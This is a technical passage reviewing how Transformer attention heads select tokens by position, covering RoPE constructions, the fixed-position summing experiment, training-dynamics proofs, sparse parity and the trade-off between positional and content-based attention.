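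Wang and colleagues also prove that, on random data, any network with fewer than Td first-layer neurons has an expected squared error of at least (T − k)/(Tk(T − 1)). In their simulation settings, where each token consists of five numbers, this minimum is about 0.1% of the target's variance, so the bound rules out an exact solution but not a useful approximation.

Neither theorem applies when the set is fixed. The average of positions 1 to 3, for example, is a linear function of the input, so a fully connected network can compute it with one linear neuron per coordinate. In these results, attention adds the ability to change the set from one input to the next without changing the weights.

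### Selecting a distance with RoPE

A RoPE head that ignores content needs the same key for every token. In Urrutia and colleagues' 2026 construction, every embedding has an extra coordinate that is always 1. The key matrix uses only that coordinate, mapping it to a fixed vector v.

A head can read the token s places back if, before RoPE is applied, its key is a vector v and its query is v rotated backwards by s times the RoPE angle θ. The logit for a query at position i and a key at position j is |v|² cos((i − j − s)θ), which reaches its maximum at j = i − s, where the two vectors point in the same direction after RoPE.

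With θ = 18°, s = 3 and a vector v of length 1, the token three places back gets a logit of 1, its two neighbours get 0.951, and the next two get 0.809. Softmax turns these logits into almost equal weights. For the neighbours' logits to be 5 below the peak, the product of the query and key lengths has to be about 100. Longer sequences need a larger gap because more tokens take weight away from the target.

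The size of the peak in attention weight matters in the 2025 version of the construction, where a number gives the index to read. Urrutia and colleagues argue that the position with the highest weight determines the answer. This holds if all the symbols differ, but can fail if they repeat. Suppose the symbols are a, b, b, b and the index is that of the first. The paper sets the angle between adjacent positions to 180° divided by the number of symbols, which is 45° here. The a gets more weight than any single b, but the three b's together get about 1.3 times as much as the a, so the head returns b. Longer queries and keys fix this by giving the a a larger share of the weight.

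The angle also has an upper limit. A cosine repeats after a full turn, so if the angle exceeds 2π/n in a sequence of n tokens, a second position can score as high as the target position. For ten tokens the limit is 36°. At 60° the logits repeat every six positions, so a head meant to read three places back gives the same weight to the token nine places back. An angle whose multiples never complete a whole number of turns avoids exact ties but not close ones. At one radian, for example, the position 44 places beyond the target gets 0.9998 of the maximum logit.

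When the angle is within the limit, one frequency gives one peak, and the logits fall off on both sides of it. This makes it poorly suited to averaging even three neighbouring tokens. With θ = 18°, a head can put the peak on the middle token and use a query vector long enough that the logits of the next tokens on either side are 5 below those of the outer two. The weights of the three are then 0.13, 0.74 and 0.13. An angle above the limit can produce several peaks, but only at regular intervals, so a single frequency cannot select a set such as "two, five and nine places back".

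Real heads have many frequencies. Each adds a cosine wave to the logit, and the query and key set the wave's height and starting point. A head with d dimensions has d/2 waves, so it has d numbers to adjust. As long as the frequencies are all different and below half a turn per token, these numbers can produce any pattern of logits over d consecutive distances. This holds in exact arithmetic, but RoPE's slowest waves barely change over a short stretch of text, so some patterns would need enormous weights.

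### "The first three tokens" and "three tokens back"

All these RoPE heads select tokens by their distance from the query. A CLS token whose query selects the token three positions back attends to position 8 when it follows ten tokens and position 18 when it follows twenty. The one-hot head from the start of this section attends to positions 1, 2 and 3 in both cases. In Yu and colleagues' model, the CLS token has no position vector of its own, so a first-layer head with this kind of encoding cannot use distance from the CLS token and can only select by absolute position.

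Suppose a RoPE head has learned to sum the first three of ten tokens by giving a high logit to tokens at distances 8, 9 and 10 from the CLS token and a logit of 0 to all others.

| Tokens before the CLS token | One-hot head reads | RoPE head reads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 12 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 8 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 only |
| 5 | 1, 2 and 3 | All tokens evenly |

In the last row, none of the three distances exists. The attention weights still have to add up to 1, so the head returns the average of everything it can attend to.

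To keep attending to the first three tokens at every length, a RoPE head has to rotate its query further as the sequence grows. In the index-lookup construction that Urrutia and colleagues published in 2025, the query depends on the sequence length n as well as the index, so each set of weights works for only one length. A deeper model could compute the adjustment itself if an earlier layer had written the CLS token's position into that token's vector, for example using the 1/t signal that Kazemnejad and colleagues constructed for causal models.

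## What does a model learn when it is trained to sum fixed positions?

Yu and colleagues trained a model on the task from the last two sections, summing the first three of ten tokens. The model learned nearly the same attention weights as the hand-built construction, with a third on each of the first three positions and almost nothing on the rest.

### The experiment

Each token is a pair of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the target, x(1) + x(2) + x(3), is also a pair of numbers. A linear layer turns each token into an embedding, and the model adds a learned vector for its position. A learned CLS token follows the ten number tokens. Its content starts at zero. In this experiment it also has its own position vector, p(11), which the paper's general theoretical model omits. The model has one attention head, with a residual connection and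 layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread. A two-layer feed-forward network then computes the answer from the CLS token's state.

The training set had 50,000 sequences, and a separate validation set had 10,000. The loss was the mean squared error. The optimiser was AdamW, a form of gradient descent that also shrinks the weights a little at every step. The learning rate started at 0.001 and fell along a cosine curve over 1,000 passes through the data. A further 1,000 passes used a rate of 0.0001.

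The trained model's validation NMSE was close to zero. A model that used only content could not get below 0.7, so the trained model must use position.

The CLS token's attention, averaged over the validation set, was 1/3 on each of positions 1, 2 and 3 and 0 elsewhere. Yu and colleagues report that the pattern was stable across samples whatever the token values, but their plot shows only the average. The average is good evidence that positions 4 to 10 each receive little attention on most inputs, because attention weights cannot be negative. If a position's average weight is 0.005, for example, its weight can exceed 0.1 on at most 5% of inputs.

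The average is weaker evidence for the first three positions. A head could give half its weight to whichever of the three tokens has the largest first coordinate, and a quarter to each of the other two. Its weights would also average a third per position, even though they depend partly on content. With a linear readout, this head would miss about 4% of the variance in the target's first coordinate and 11% in the second. The low validation error is evidence against such a head, but the paper doesn't report the size of the error or how much the weights vary.

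### Why a third each

A short calculation explains the equal weights. Suppose the head gives the ten positions the weights a₁ to a₁₀ on every input, and that layer normalisation comes after the attention, as the order of the paper's description suggests. The embedding and the value matrix are linear, and the position vectors only add a constant to the output. All the head passes on about the tokens is then the weighted average a₁x(1) + … + a₁₀x(10). The best prediction of the target from this average has

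NMSE = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃)² / (3(a₁² + … + a₁₀²)).

No later network, however large, can improve on this, because the best prediction from the average is linear when the tokens are normally distributed. The NMSE is zero only if the first three weights are equal and the others are zero. Softmax weights add up to 1, so each of the three must be 1/3.

| Weights on positions 1, 2, 3 | Weight on each other position | Lowest possible NMSE |
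|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The feed-forward network still has to turn the mean into a sum. Layer normalisation makes this slightly harder because it discards the length of the vector. But part of the vector is constant, coming from the CLS token and the position vectors, and the network can recover the size of the sum by comparing the rest of the vector with that part.

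Using a CLS token removes one way for content to affect the attention weights. An ordinary token's query contains that token's content, but the CLS query is the same for every input, so content can enter only through the keys. For a token (u₁, u₂), the content part of the logit is b₁u₁ + b₂u₂, where b₁ and b₂ depend on the model's learned weights. The head attends by position alone once training has brought b₁ and b₂ to zero.

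This is far easier than cancelling the content of a language model's whole vocabulary. All tokens in the summing task also come from the same distribution, so a token's content carries no information about its position, and attending to content doesn't help.

The architecture also affects what the model learns. *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that needs no selective attention. Its encoder writes each token's content into a block of coordinates reserved for that position. A head that attends evenly to all T tokens returns the whole sequence side by side, with every number divided by T, and the feed-forward network extracts the relevant parts. For ten two-dimensional tokens this takes 20 dimensions. Such a model could sum the first three tokens perfectly with a weight of 0.1 on every position. The trained model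 could not do this, because a linear embedding with an added position vector stores every token's content in the same coordinates, so only the attention weights could distinguish the positions.

### Retrieving the highest-scoring token

The summing experiment is part of *InfoFlow*, a framework for estimating, before training, how many parameters a Transformer needs for a task. For each token and layer, the framework lists the input positions whose information the token's state still holds. Yu and colleagues describe three ways in which attention extends these lists, without claiming that these are the only ones. The summing model is their example of "specific position aggregation". The other two are "max-position retrieval", in which a head passes on the token with the highest logit, and "global information aggregation", in which a head gathers the whole sequence into one state.

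To study max-position retrieval, they trained two-layer models on sequences of 64 tokens. The target depended on the highest score that any token reached under each of six scoring functions. From each token's state after the first attention layer, they fitted separate linear maps to reconstruct the tokens to which a given head had given the highest and second-highest attention weights. They then compared the reconstruction errors with those of untrained models.

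| Heads in layers 1 and 2 | Error for the top token, untrained | Error for the top token, trained | Ratio, top token | Ratio, second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 0.32–0.49 | 0.030–0.032 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.78–1.09 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.31–0.38 | 0.17–0.24 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.93–1.09 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.32–0.34 | 0.12–0.25 | 0.34–0.78 | 1.02–1.06 |

With six first-layer heads, one for each scoring function, training cut the error for the top token by a factor of 10 or more. With five heads, the error fell only by factors of about 1.3 to 3, although the paper's main text describes an order-of-magnitude reduction in every configuration.

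Training made almost no difference for the second token. In all seven configurations Yu and colleagues tested, the error after training was between 0.39 and 0.42. The lowest ratio of error after training to error before it, 0.78, came from a head whose error before training was unusually high.

They also prove a limit on retrieving the token with the k-th highest score, for k ≥ 2. The proof assumes that logits never fall as scores rise and that the network's weights are bounded. It fixes the k − 1 highest-scoring tokens and lets each of the others take about 1/ε distinguishable values, where ε is the permitted error. For T tokens, this gives roughly (1/ε)^(T−k+1) sequences. An n-dimensional head reduces each sequence to n + 1 numbers: n weighted sums and the total by which softmax divides. If T is much larger than n, some sequences with clearly different k-th scores produce almost the same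 output. To separate them, the feed-forward network needs at least about (1/ε)^((T−k)/(n+1) − 1) parameters. With 64 tokens, a six-dimensional head and k = 2, halving the error multiplies this minimum by more than 200.

The recovery results support this theorem less strongly than Yu and colleagues suggest. The training target never depends on the second-highest token, so keeping information about that token would not have reduced the training loss. A linear map would also miss information stored in a nonlinear form. A fairer test would be to train a model to output the second-highest score and measure how the error changes with sequence length.

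### How one head can read three positions at once

One head can read all three positions, even if softmax can efficiently retrieve only the top token, because the summing task requires only the sum of the three tokens. That sum is two numbers, and the head outputs it divided by three, so the feed-forward network doesn't have to separate the tokens.

The trained head could not supply the three tokens separately, because it weights them equally. Equal weights make the sum exact but lose the order of the tokens. For example, if the first coordinates of the tokens at positions 1 to 3 are 1, 3 and 2, the head returns 2 for that coordinate, and it also returns 2 if they are 3, 1 and 2.

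The three positions also tie for the highest logit. A head that selects by position can produce this tie easily, because it can give positions 1, 2 and 3 the same logit whatever tokens are there. A head that ranks tokens by a continuous score almost never produces an exact tie, and if its logits are far enough apart to exclude the other tokens, one token usually gets much more attention than the rest.

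Some sums are hard for a single head. In the 2025 paper, Yu and colleagues trained one-layer models to add up four maxima, each being the highest score in the sequence under a different scoring function. The four highest-scoring tokens are usually different, and their positions change from input to input. With fewer than four heads, the error grew as sequence length increased from 8 tokens to 128. With four heads, it was around one millionth at every length. Each scoring function needed its own head because one query produces only one ranking of the tokens. The three fixed positions can share a head because the same query can select all of them on every input, and because their tokens enter the sum in the same way.

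### The parameter cost of each mechanism

*InfoFlow* scores each mechanism based on how many input numbers the feed-forward layers must pack into a token's state and recover from it. Let d be the number of coordinates per token and E the embedding dimension. The last column of the table shows how the parameter count changes when the permitted error halves, in a first layer with one head, T = 10, d = 2 and E = 4.

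| Mechanism | Parameters for error ε | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| Max-position retrieval, with m input tokens in the updated state | (1/ε)^(md/E − 1) | No growth (m = 1) |
| Global aggregation | (1/ε)^(Td/E − 1) | × 16 |
| Aggregation of k fixed positions, each state holding up to r input tokens | (1/ε)^(krd/E − 1) | × 1.4 (k = 3, r = 1) |

If the exponent is negative, the state can hold all the numbers, and the resources needed don't grow with precision. For three fixed positions, the exponent is negative when E is above 6. The factor r matters in deeper layers, where a single token's state may already hold information from several inputs. Reading three states that each carry two tokens takes as many resources as reading six tokens directly.

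The formulas rest on a theorem about compression. If an encoder compresses more numbers into a state than the state has dimensions, some clearly different inputs end up very close together, and the decoder must be steep enough to separate them. With bounded weights, a steeper decoder needs more neurons, so the theorem gives a minimum number of neurons for a given worst-case error. For the average error, Yu and colleagues also construct an encoder and decoder that pack the binary digits of several numbers into one, using about (1/ε)^(md/E) neurons for m tokens. The minimum and the construction differ by a factor of 1/ε.

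The formula overestimates what the summing task requires because it assumes the model must recover all six numbers in the three tokens, when the answer needs only two. A four-dimensional embedding could in principle carry the sum exactly, yet the formula requires more resources as the error falls. It is better suited to targets that need the tokens separately, such as the largest of the three.

The framework's successful predictions don't test its account of position either. Yu and colleagues correctly predicted how many heads a two-layer model needs to add up D maxima over pairs of tokens. For D = 2, the NMSE was 0.00006 with two heads in each layer, but 0.06 with only one in the first layer and 0.04 with only one in the second. They also correctly predicted that a task comparing three tokens at a time would get much harder with length. The NMSE rose from about 0.001 at three tokens to about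 0.85 at sixteen. Neither set of models had a positional encoding. The summing experiment is the paper's only evidence for specific position aggregation, and it doesn't measure how large a model needs to be to do it. To measure that, one could train models to return the three tokens separately and vary the embedding dimension and the size of the feed-forward network.

### What the experiment leaves open

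The most obvious control that Yu and colleagues don't report is the same model without position vectors. Its NMSE should be no lower than 0.7. A clearly lower error on new sequences would mean that the data or the code was leaking positional information.

They also don't say how many times they trained the model, although they ran their experiment on pairs of tokens with 16 random seeds. Training the model with several seeds would show whether it always learns this solution. For each trained model, the permutation test by Urrutia and colleagues could replace the average attention plot and directly measure how much the attention weights depend on content.

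This target favours a position-only head. A stricter target would be the weighted sum 3x(1) + 2x(2) + x(3). By the same reasoning as for the plain sum, the attention weights should then be 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The head would need exact differences between the logits of the three chosen positions, and those logits would still have to be much larger than the rest.

The difference x(1) − x(2) would be an even more revealing target, because no single head with fixed weights can get below an NMSE of 0.5 on it. With one-dimensional tokens, a head could do better by making its logits depend on content. If the logits at positions 1 and 2 rise with the token's value, the ratio of the two attention weights depends on x(1) − x(2), and the feed-forward network can recover that ratio using the position vectors in the values. An NMSE below 0.5 would therefore show that the model no longer used position-only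 attention when it wasn't good enough for the task.

Summing positions 2, 5 and 9 should be exactly as easy as summing three neighbouring positions. Learned position vectors start out random and independent, so the vector for position 2 is no more similar to the one for position 3 than to the one for position 9. Since the tokens are also independent and the CLS token can attend to all of them, renumbering the positions gives an equivalent training problem. Wang and colleagues trained a related model to average arbitrary sets of three positions out of 200, and its error approached zero, although its input specified which positions to average. Whether the positions are neighbours could matter with sinusoidal or rotary encodings, which treat nearby positions as similar.

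Because every sequence has ten tokens, the experiment also doesn't show whether the head has learned an absolute or a relative rule. Training on several lengths would settle this, but it would make the task harder because the CLS token's position vector is p(T + 1), so its query would vary with sequence length.

Such a control could follow an experiment in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026), which trained one-head models to copy the token a fixed distance before the end. The training sequences had 8 to 16 tokens, and the test sequences had up to 48. When the target was one place back, models with learned position vectors had an accuracy across eight seeds of 1.00 at the training lengths and about 0.07 beyond them, where guessing gives 0.05. A model trained on the summing task might do better on longer sequences, because its target positions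 stay at the start, where the vectors are trained at every length. However, the vectors beyond the longest training sequence would still be untrained, and some could draw attention away from the first three tokens.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their three mechanisms come from synthetic tasks and need validation in real Transformers. The 2025 paper tested its theory on text retrieval and image classification, but those experiments varied the number of heads and did not examine selection by position. An intermediate step would be to replace the random pairs with word embeddings from real sentences and keep the sum of the first three as the target. The correct weights would still be known, but the head would have to cancel content in many dimensions. Some words are also more common at the start of a sentence, so the head could partly use content instead of position.

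## How does training find the right positions, and when does it prefer them to content?

Training can find fixed positions because each one carries some information about the target on its own. Suppose the target is the average of the first three of ten independent tokens with mean 0 and variance 1. The head starts with a weight of 0.1 on every token, and the output layer multiplies the head's average by α. Under squared error, gradient descent moves the logit of position j in proportion to α times the covariance between the model's error and x(j) − x̄, where x̄ is the average of all ten tokens. This covariance is 1/3 − 1/10 = 0.233 for positions 1, 2 and 3, and −0.1 for the other seven. So the first step that moves the logits raises the three correct ones equally and lowers the rest.

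Content gets no such push when the tokens come from a normal distribution. Suppose each logit also includes a term b·x(j), with b starting at 0. The push on b is proportional to the average, over inputs, of the error times the variance of the tokens in the sequence. Flipping the sign of every token flips the sign of the error but doesn't change the variance. Under a normal distribution, the flipped sequence is as likely as the original, so the pushes cancel and b stays at zero. They may not cancel if the distribution is skewed.

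### Only the position block grows

Wang and colleagues proved that a similar separation lasts throughout training in a model where the positions to average vary by input. Each input has T tokens, each with d normally distributed numbers, and a random list of k positions, supplied as a ready-made query vector. The merged query-key matrix W has one block for each of the four terms of a logit. All weights start at zero, and in the simplest version of the proof the query token has no content.

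With one-hot position vectors, three of the four blocks of W stay at zero at every step. The position-position block always has the form C(I − J/T), where I is the identity matrix, J is a matrix of ones, and C is a number that grows during training. The value matrix is always α times a matrix that copies the content. The proof therefore only has to track C and α, even though W has 42,025 entries when d = 5 and T = 200. The J/T term subtracts the same amount from every logit, so softmax cancels it. This leaves the head built by hand earlier, with logits that are higher by C at the listed positions.

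α has to change first, because while it is zero the head has no effect on the output and the attention cannot improve. The best α depends on the attention pattern, so it also changes during training. For three positions out of 200, it starts at 1, rises to about 4.6 while the attention is half-formed, and returns to 1 once the head attends only to the listed tokens. A large part of the proof shows that α never exceeds its best value by enough to make C fall.

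The three listed positions together hold 1.5% of the weight at C = 0, half at C = 4.2, and 99.7% at C = 10. Progress is fast until they hold a sizeable share, and then it slows. Late in training, the loss after t steps is proportional to 1/t, so cutting it to a tenth takes ten times as many steps and raises C by only about 1.15.

By the convergence theorem, the loss falls below ε within a number of steps proportional to T²d/(ηε), up to logarithmic factors, where η is the learning rate. The theorem requires at least two listed positions and fewer than T/4, so three out of ten is slightly too many. Because it uses the exact average loss over all possible inputs, it doesn't estimate how many training examples a model needs, which Wang and colleagues leave as an open question.

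A second theorem covers shorter, nearly orthogonal random vectors in place of the one-hot ones, with new vectors drawn at each step. The position-position block then becomes C times the identity matrix, and the bound on training time gains another term. The required width grows in proportion to d + k log T. In the simulations, the Transformer's token vectors had 175 coordinates, while an exact fully connected network would need 1,000 first-layer neurons.

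The simulated model trained on fresh batches of 256 inputs. Its loss went to zero at the predicted 1/t rate, and W converged to the predicted direction. A smaller model started from random weights instead of zeros. This is a useful check because starting at exactly zero could hide an instability. In the smaller model too, the position-position block approached a multiple of the identity matrix and the other three blocks shrank to zero.

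Wang and colleagues also compared redrawn position vectors with a fixed set. They trained on 200 tokens and tested on 250, 300, 350 and 400. With redrawn vectors, the error on the longer sequences approached zero after about 10,000 steps. With fixed vectors, it levelled off above zero. A likely reason is that W adapts to accidental overlaps among the fixed vectors, which doesn't help with the new vectors for positions 201 onwards. Redrawing the vectors prevents this adaptation. For redrawn vectors, a corollary shows that the loss at length T₂ is at most a constant times (T₂/T₁)² times the training loss at length T₁, provided the vectors have enough dimensions for the longer sequence.

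### A previous-token head in two dimensions

In the proof, content and position have separate coordinates. In *Sparse attention 4*, Liu trained a model in which they share just two coordinates. Liu reused the task and model from the earlier experiment without positional encoding, which had four tokens and a vocabulary of 30, but added a learned position vector to each token embedding. The model then learned the task approximately.

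During training, the position vector of the previous token moved away from the other three, roughly along the direction s = (1, 1). The previous token ended up on the negative side and the other three, including the current token, on the positive side. The merged query-key matrix W had the rows (−0.41, 1.35) and (0.19, −2.25), so sᵀWs is about −1.1. The logit is therefore negative for two positions on the same side and positive for two on opposite sides. The only token on the opposite side from the current token is the previous one, which the current token should read.

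The head selects more sharply when the position vectors are farther apart. If they are at s and −s, the previous token's logit is about 2.2 higher, and that token gets 76% of the attention weight. Doubling the vectors' distance from the origin quadruples the logit difference and raises the token's share to 99.96%.

Content still affects this head, which cannot be exactly position-only. The 30 token embeddings spread out around a circle and so use both dimensions. Only a zero query would give them all the same score, and it would also remove any effect of position. This fits the other results, in which relative error grew with a larger vocabulary or a longer context and shrank with more embedding dimensions. Liu argues instead that the dot product is an inefficient way to compare positions, since one dimension should be enough with a better-chosen comparison. Both explanations could be right.

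With a vocabulary of 100, training was slower with a learning rate of 0.1 than with 0.01, although the position vectors still separated. The larger steps made neighbouring token embeddings swap places on the circle, and one swap caused a spike in the loss around step 6,000. The model had learned which position to read but had not yet learned to represent the tokens well. In this experiment, "the previous token" and "the token at position 3" are the same rule because every sequence has four tokens.

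### When no single position gives a clue

In both of these tasks, each relevant token gives some information about the answer by itself, but this isn't true in sparse parity, also called sparse XOR. The input is a row of bits, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them at fixed positions. If any one of the k bits is unknown, the label is equally likely to be 1 or −1.

A Transformer can compute parity without selective attention. When six of 100 bits matter, one construction has the head put a sixth of its weight on each relevant position and return the average of the six bits. This average has seven possible values, spaced 1/3 apart. The label alternates from each value to the next, so a feed-forward network only has to fit a zigzag through seven points.

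In another construction, the head attends evenly and returns all 100 bits side by side, each divided by 100, as in the model of Yu and colleagues that gives each position its own coordinates. The feed-forward network then adds the six relevant coordinates and applies the same zigzag. Neighboring sums are now only 0.02 apart, so the zigzag has a slope of 100 instead of 6, which takes larger weights but hardly any more neurons. A model that computes parity correctly may therefore have no head that selects by position, and the only way to tell is to check its attention weights.

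Even one layer of attention fails if the position vectors are added and the values are linear. The head then outputs only the number of −1s among the 100 bits, which explains less than a billionth of the variance in the label.

Other functions of a few bits lie between averaging and parity. At first, with uniform attention and a linear readout, training pushes attention toward a relevant position in proportion to the covariance between the label and the bit there.

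| Label, coded as 1 or −1 | Covariance with one relevant bit |
|---|---|
| Majority of three bits | 0.5 |
| AND of three bits | 0.25 |
| AND of six bits | 0.03 |
| Parity of two or more bits | 0 |

For parity, a nonlinear readout pushes attention toward the right positions only very weakly. While attention is even, the readout depends only on how many bits are 1. For the parity of six bits out of 100, and a readout whose slope has a mean square of 1, the relevant covariance is at most about 0.0001. Distinguishing that from zero takes on the order of 75 million examples, which is also the number of ways to choose five bits out of 100.

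The theory of fully connected networks gives a similar figure. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a lower bound on the number of examples that networks of limited width need to find the k relevant bits out of d, when they train by gradient descent on fresh examples. That number grows at least as d^(k−1). Researchers had already identified this search in 2022 and 2023 as the hard part, rather than the multiplication that follows it. Because of the search, accuracy stays flat for a long stretch of training and then rises suddenly.

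Panigrahi and colleagues found that adding heads sped up learning more than enlarging each head or widening the feed-forward network did. They describe extra heads as parallel search queries. This makes sense if each head starts with a slightly different random attention pattern, because adding heads then raises the chance that one happens to attend slightly more to the relevant positions.

Hints about the positions can also help a model learn. A fully connected network with 50,000 hidden neurons learned the six-bit task between about 9.7 and 10.8 million steps, when its accuracy rose. In the middle of that rise, its output correlated with each of the six relevant bits separately, and the correlation faded afterwards. A student network with 100 hidden neurons trained for a million steps on the outputs of a saved copy of the larger network, and then on those of its final version. It reached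 100% accuracy if the saved copy came from the middle of the rise, but not if it came from the beginning or the end. The final version gives almost perfect labels, so the students that failed had lacked a clue to each position. Four-head Transformers also learned faster from a series of saved copies of a 32-head model.

### A teacher that uses both position and content

In the tasks so far, position was the only useful cue. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, studied a target that rewards attention to position and attention to content. A fixed "teacher" produces the correct outputs with the attention table

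(1 − ω) × (a table computed from the tokens' content) + ω × A,

where A is a fixed table of weights and ω sets its share. At ω = 1 the teacher attends by position alone, and at ω = 0 by content alone. The main experiments use two-token sequences and a table A in which each token gives itself a weight of 0.6 and the other token 0.4.

The student is a single attention layer with one trainable vector q, used for both queries and keys. The two tokens have opposite position vectors, p and −p. Each token's score is the dot product of q with the sum of its content and position vectors, and the logit between two tokens is the product of their scores. If q points along p, one score tends to be positive and the other negative, so each token attends more to itself than to the other, as A requires. If q points along the teacher's content vector, the student reproduces the part of the teacher's attention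 that depends on content.

Cui and colleagues found that the training loss has both a positional minimum and a content-based one. The positional minimum is lower when the number of training examples per embedding dimension, n/d, is below a threshold α_c, and the content-based minimum is lower above it. They derived this for the limit in which n and d grow together, using methods from statistical physics and assuming one convergence step that they did not prove. Gradient descent with d = 1,000 closely matched the predictions.

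When data is scarce, the student may learn to use position instead of content because position leaves fewer unknowns. The student already has p, so it only needs to learn how far to move along it. The teacher's content vector has d unknown entries, and each example reveals only the attention between two tokens, which depends on two numbers. Finding the vector's direction therefore takes a number of examples proportional to d.

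The threshold rises with ω, because a larger positional share makes the content-based part harder to detect. It also rises when the tokens are correlated or when the student has separate query and key vectors. A trainable value matrix barely changes it. A different table A, with most of the weight on the other token, shifted the threshold but did not change the overall pattern.

The baseline is a purely positional model, which replaces attention with a trainable two-by-two table of weights that are the same for every input. It learns the teacher's average attention table. Below α_c, the baseline has a lower test error than the attention layer. The positional minimum is only partly positional, since q also multiplies each token's content and so adds noise to the logits. The attention layer overtakes the baseline at a second threshold, α_l, which was at or above α_c in every setting Cui and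 colleagues tried. For ω = 0.3, they plot both thresholds below 2, which means fewer than 2,000 examples at d = 1,000.

These thresholds determine which minimum is lower, but training may not reach that minimum. To reach the content-based minimum in the main experiments, Cui and colleagues started q at the teacher's content vector, which would not be available when training a real model. They also ran the Adam optimiser from random starts at n/d = 2. With d = 100, it could end in either minimum. At larger d, it found the content-based minimum less often than the positional one, and in many runs it found neither. So a model may keep attending by position even when it has enough data for a better solution based on content.

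### Two ways to count letters

A task can also have a positional solution and a content-based solution that work equally well. In a second experiment, Cui and colleagues trained small Transformers to replace each token in a sequence with the number of times it occurs, so A, B, B, C, A, B becomes 2, 3, 3, 1, 2, 3. Each sequence had 15 tokens drawn from 15 letters.

Each solution was obtained by holding some of the weights at zero, so that attention could use only position or only content. After training on 35,000 sequences, both versions got about 99.9% of new cases right. In the positional version, each token gave extra weight to itself and spread the rest evenly, and the feed-forward network did the counting. In the content-based version, identical tokens attended to each other.

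They then released the frozen weights, added a little noise, and trained for another 100 passes through the data. Both solutions barely changed. The weights moved by about 0.5, compared with about 160 in the original training. Which method a model uses to count may therefore depend on where training starts. The experiment does not show which solution an unrestricted model would find, because the frozen weights determined which one each model learned.

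A head can become position-only even in a task like this one, where the answer doesn't depend on position. The "positional" head is useful here because its weights don't depend on content, which gives the feed-forward network a stable summary of the whole sequence.

### Following numbers and following letters

Urrutia and colleagues tracked attention by position and by content during training, using two tasks with the same structure. In the number task, the last token is the number of places to go back. If the model lands on another number, it goes back again, until it reaches a letter. For the sequence a, b, c, d, 3, 1, 2, the final 2 leads to the 3, which leads to b. In the letter task, the tokens are pairs, and the second letter of each pair matches the first letter of the next pair to visit. For a3, b1, cb, dc, the final dc leads to cb, which leads to the answer, b1.

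Each task had its own 12-layer RoPE model with one head per layer, trained on 432,000 sequences. Each sequence had 17 tokens and required one to four hops, and only the prediction of the final answer counted toward the loss. During training, each head received a positional score and a symbolic score, both based on swapping tokens. A head counted as pure once one score was high and the other low.

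Both scores started high in every head because untrained attention is nearly uniform, and uniform attention passes both tests. The scores then diverged, and accuracy peaked only after the heads had become purely positional or purely symbolic. The number task produced both kinds of head, while the letter task produced only symbolic ones.

The number model learned one-hop sequences first, then two, three and four hops, as positional heads appeared one after another. The letter model learned all four lengths at nearly the same time, once the head in the last layer had become symbolic. That layer has to carry the answer to the output for every sequence, so the model couldn't learn even the one-hop cases earlier.

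The attention patterns show how positional heads follow a chain of numbers. A head uses the number in the query to choose a position, and copies the content there only if it is a letter. In the example above, the 3 refers to the token three places back, so one layer copies the b from there to the position of the 3. In the same layer, the final 2 attends to the position of the 3 but copies nothing, because that position does not yet hold a letter. In the next positional layer, the 2 attends to the same position again and copies the b. The heads therefore solve the chain from the far end. The constructed version of this head filters out numbers in the value matrix, which turns them into zeros, so the attention weights stay purely positional.

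Once the answer has reached the last token, the remaining layers only need to keep it there. Urrutia and colleagues note that a head could do this by position, with each token attending zero places back to itself, or by content. Their trained models did it by content. This is the only step in the two tasks where either method would work, since Urrutia and colleagues prove that following numbers cannot be purely symbolic and following letters cannot be purely positional. A preference for content with plentiful data would fit the result of Cui and colleagues, but the two models differ in too many ways for this to test it.

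The timing does not prove that pure heads cause high accuracy, since both could result from the same improvement in the weights. A stronger test would be to prevent a head from becoming positional during training and check whether the model gets stuck at a certain number of hops.

### One RoPE head does most of the work

With one head per layer, no two heads in a layer can compete for the same role. Gu and colleagues studied six-layer models with several heads per layer. The models had to give the distance between two "trigger" words in a random sequence, which required recognising the words and comparing their positions. Models using RoPE learned the task fastest and most accurately, followed by those that added position vectors to the embeddings.

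They then set the output of one head at a time to zero. In the RoPE model, removing a single head in the first layer cut accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other head had almost no effect. They call this the "single-head deposit pattern". It did not appear when a RoPE model had to count trigger words, a task where position doesn't matter.

Accuracy also stayed close to its best when only one or two heads used RoPE and the rest had no positional encoding. Once one head has learned to measure the distance, the remaining error does little to train the others to measure it too.

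Gu and colleagues argue that RoPE itself causes the concentration. In their analysis, the gradients that favor the correct distance add up under RoPE, and a small lead for one head grows exponentially as the gradient passes back through the layers. They prove that the gradients cancel under ALiBi for at least one batch of examples, but not that they cancel in ordinary training. The comparison with a model that has no positional encoding is also weak, because that model got only 3.5% of the distances right, so removing any of its heads could do little harm.

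A better test added absolute position vectors to the input of a RoPE model. The first layer then divided the work among its heads, but the concentration reappeared in deeper layers. Removing the added vectors from the model's internal states hurt accuracy more than removing random vectors of the same length, but only in the first two layers. In later layers, the model seems to have relied on RoPE for position.

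Zeroing a head's output measures how much the model depends on that head, but not how the head selects tokens. The task also requires finding the trigger words, so the important head may well combine position with content.

Finally, they tried MLA, an attention design from DeepSeek in which each head's logit has one part with RoPE and one without. With MLA, no single head was indispensable.

| Model | Accuracy, distance between trigger words | Accuracy, number of trigger words |
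|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 92.6% | 69.4% |
| MLA | 88.3% | 97.4% |
| No positional encoding | 3.5% | 77.7% |

Gu and colleagues say MLA's results are more balanced because it prevents over-specialisation. That can explain only part of the gain in counting. Removing RoPE also removes any over-specialised RoPE head, but it raises accuracy only from 69% to 78%, so the other 20 points must come from something else in MLA's design.

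## How can one tell whether a head selects by position?

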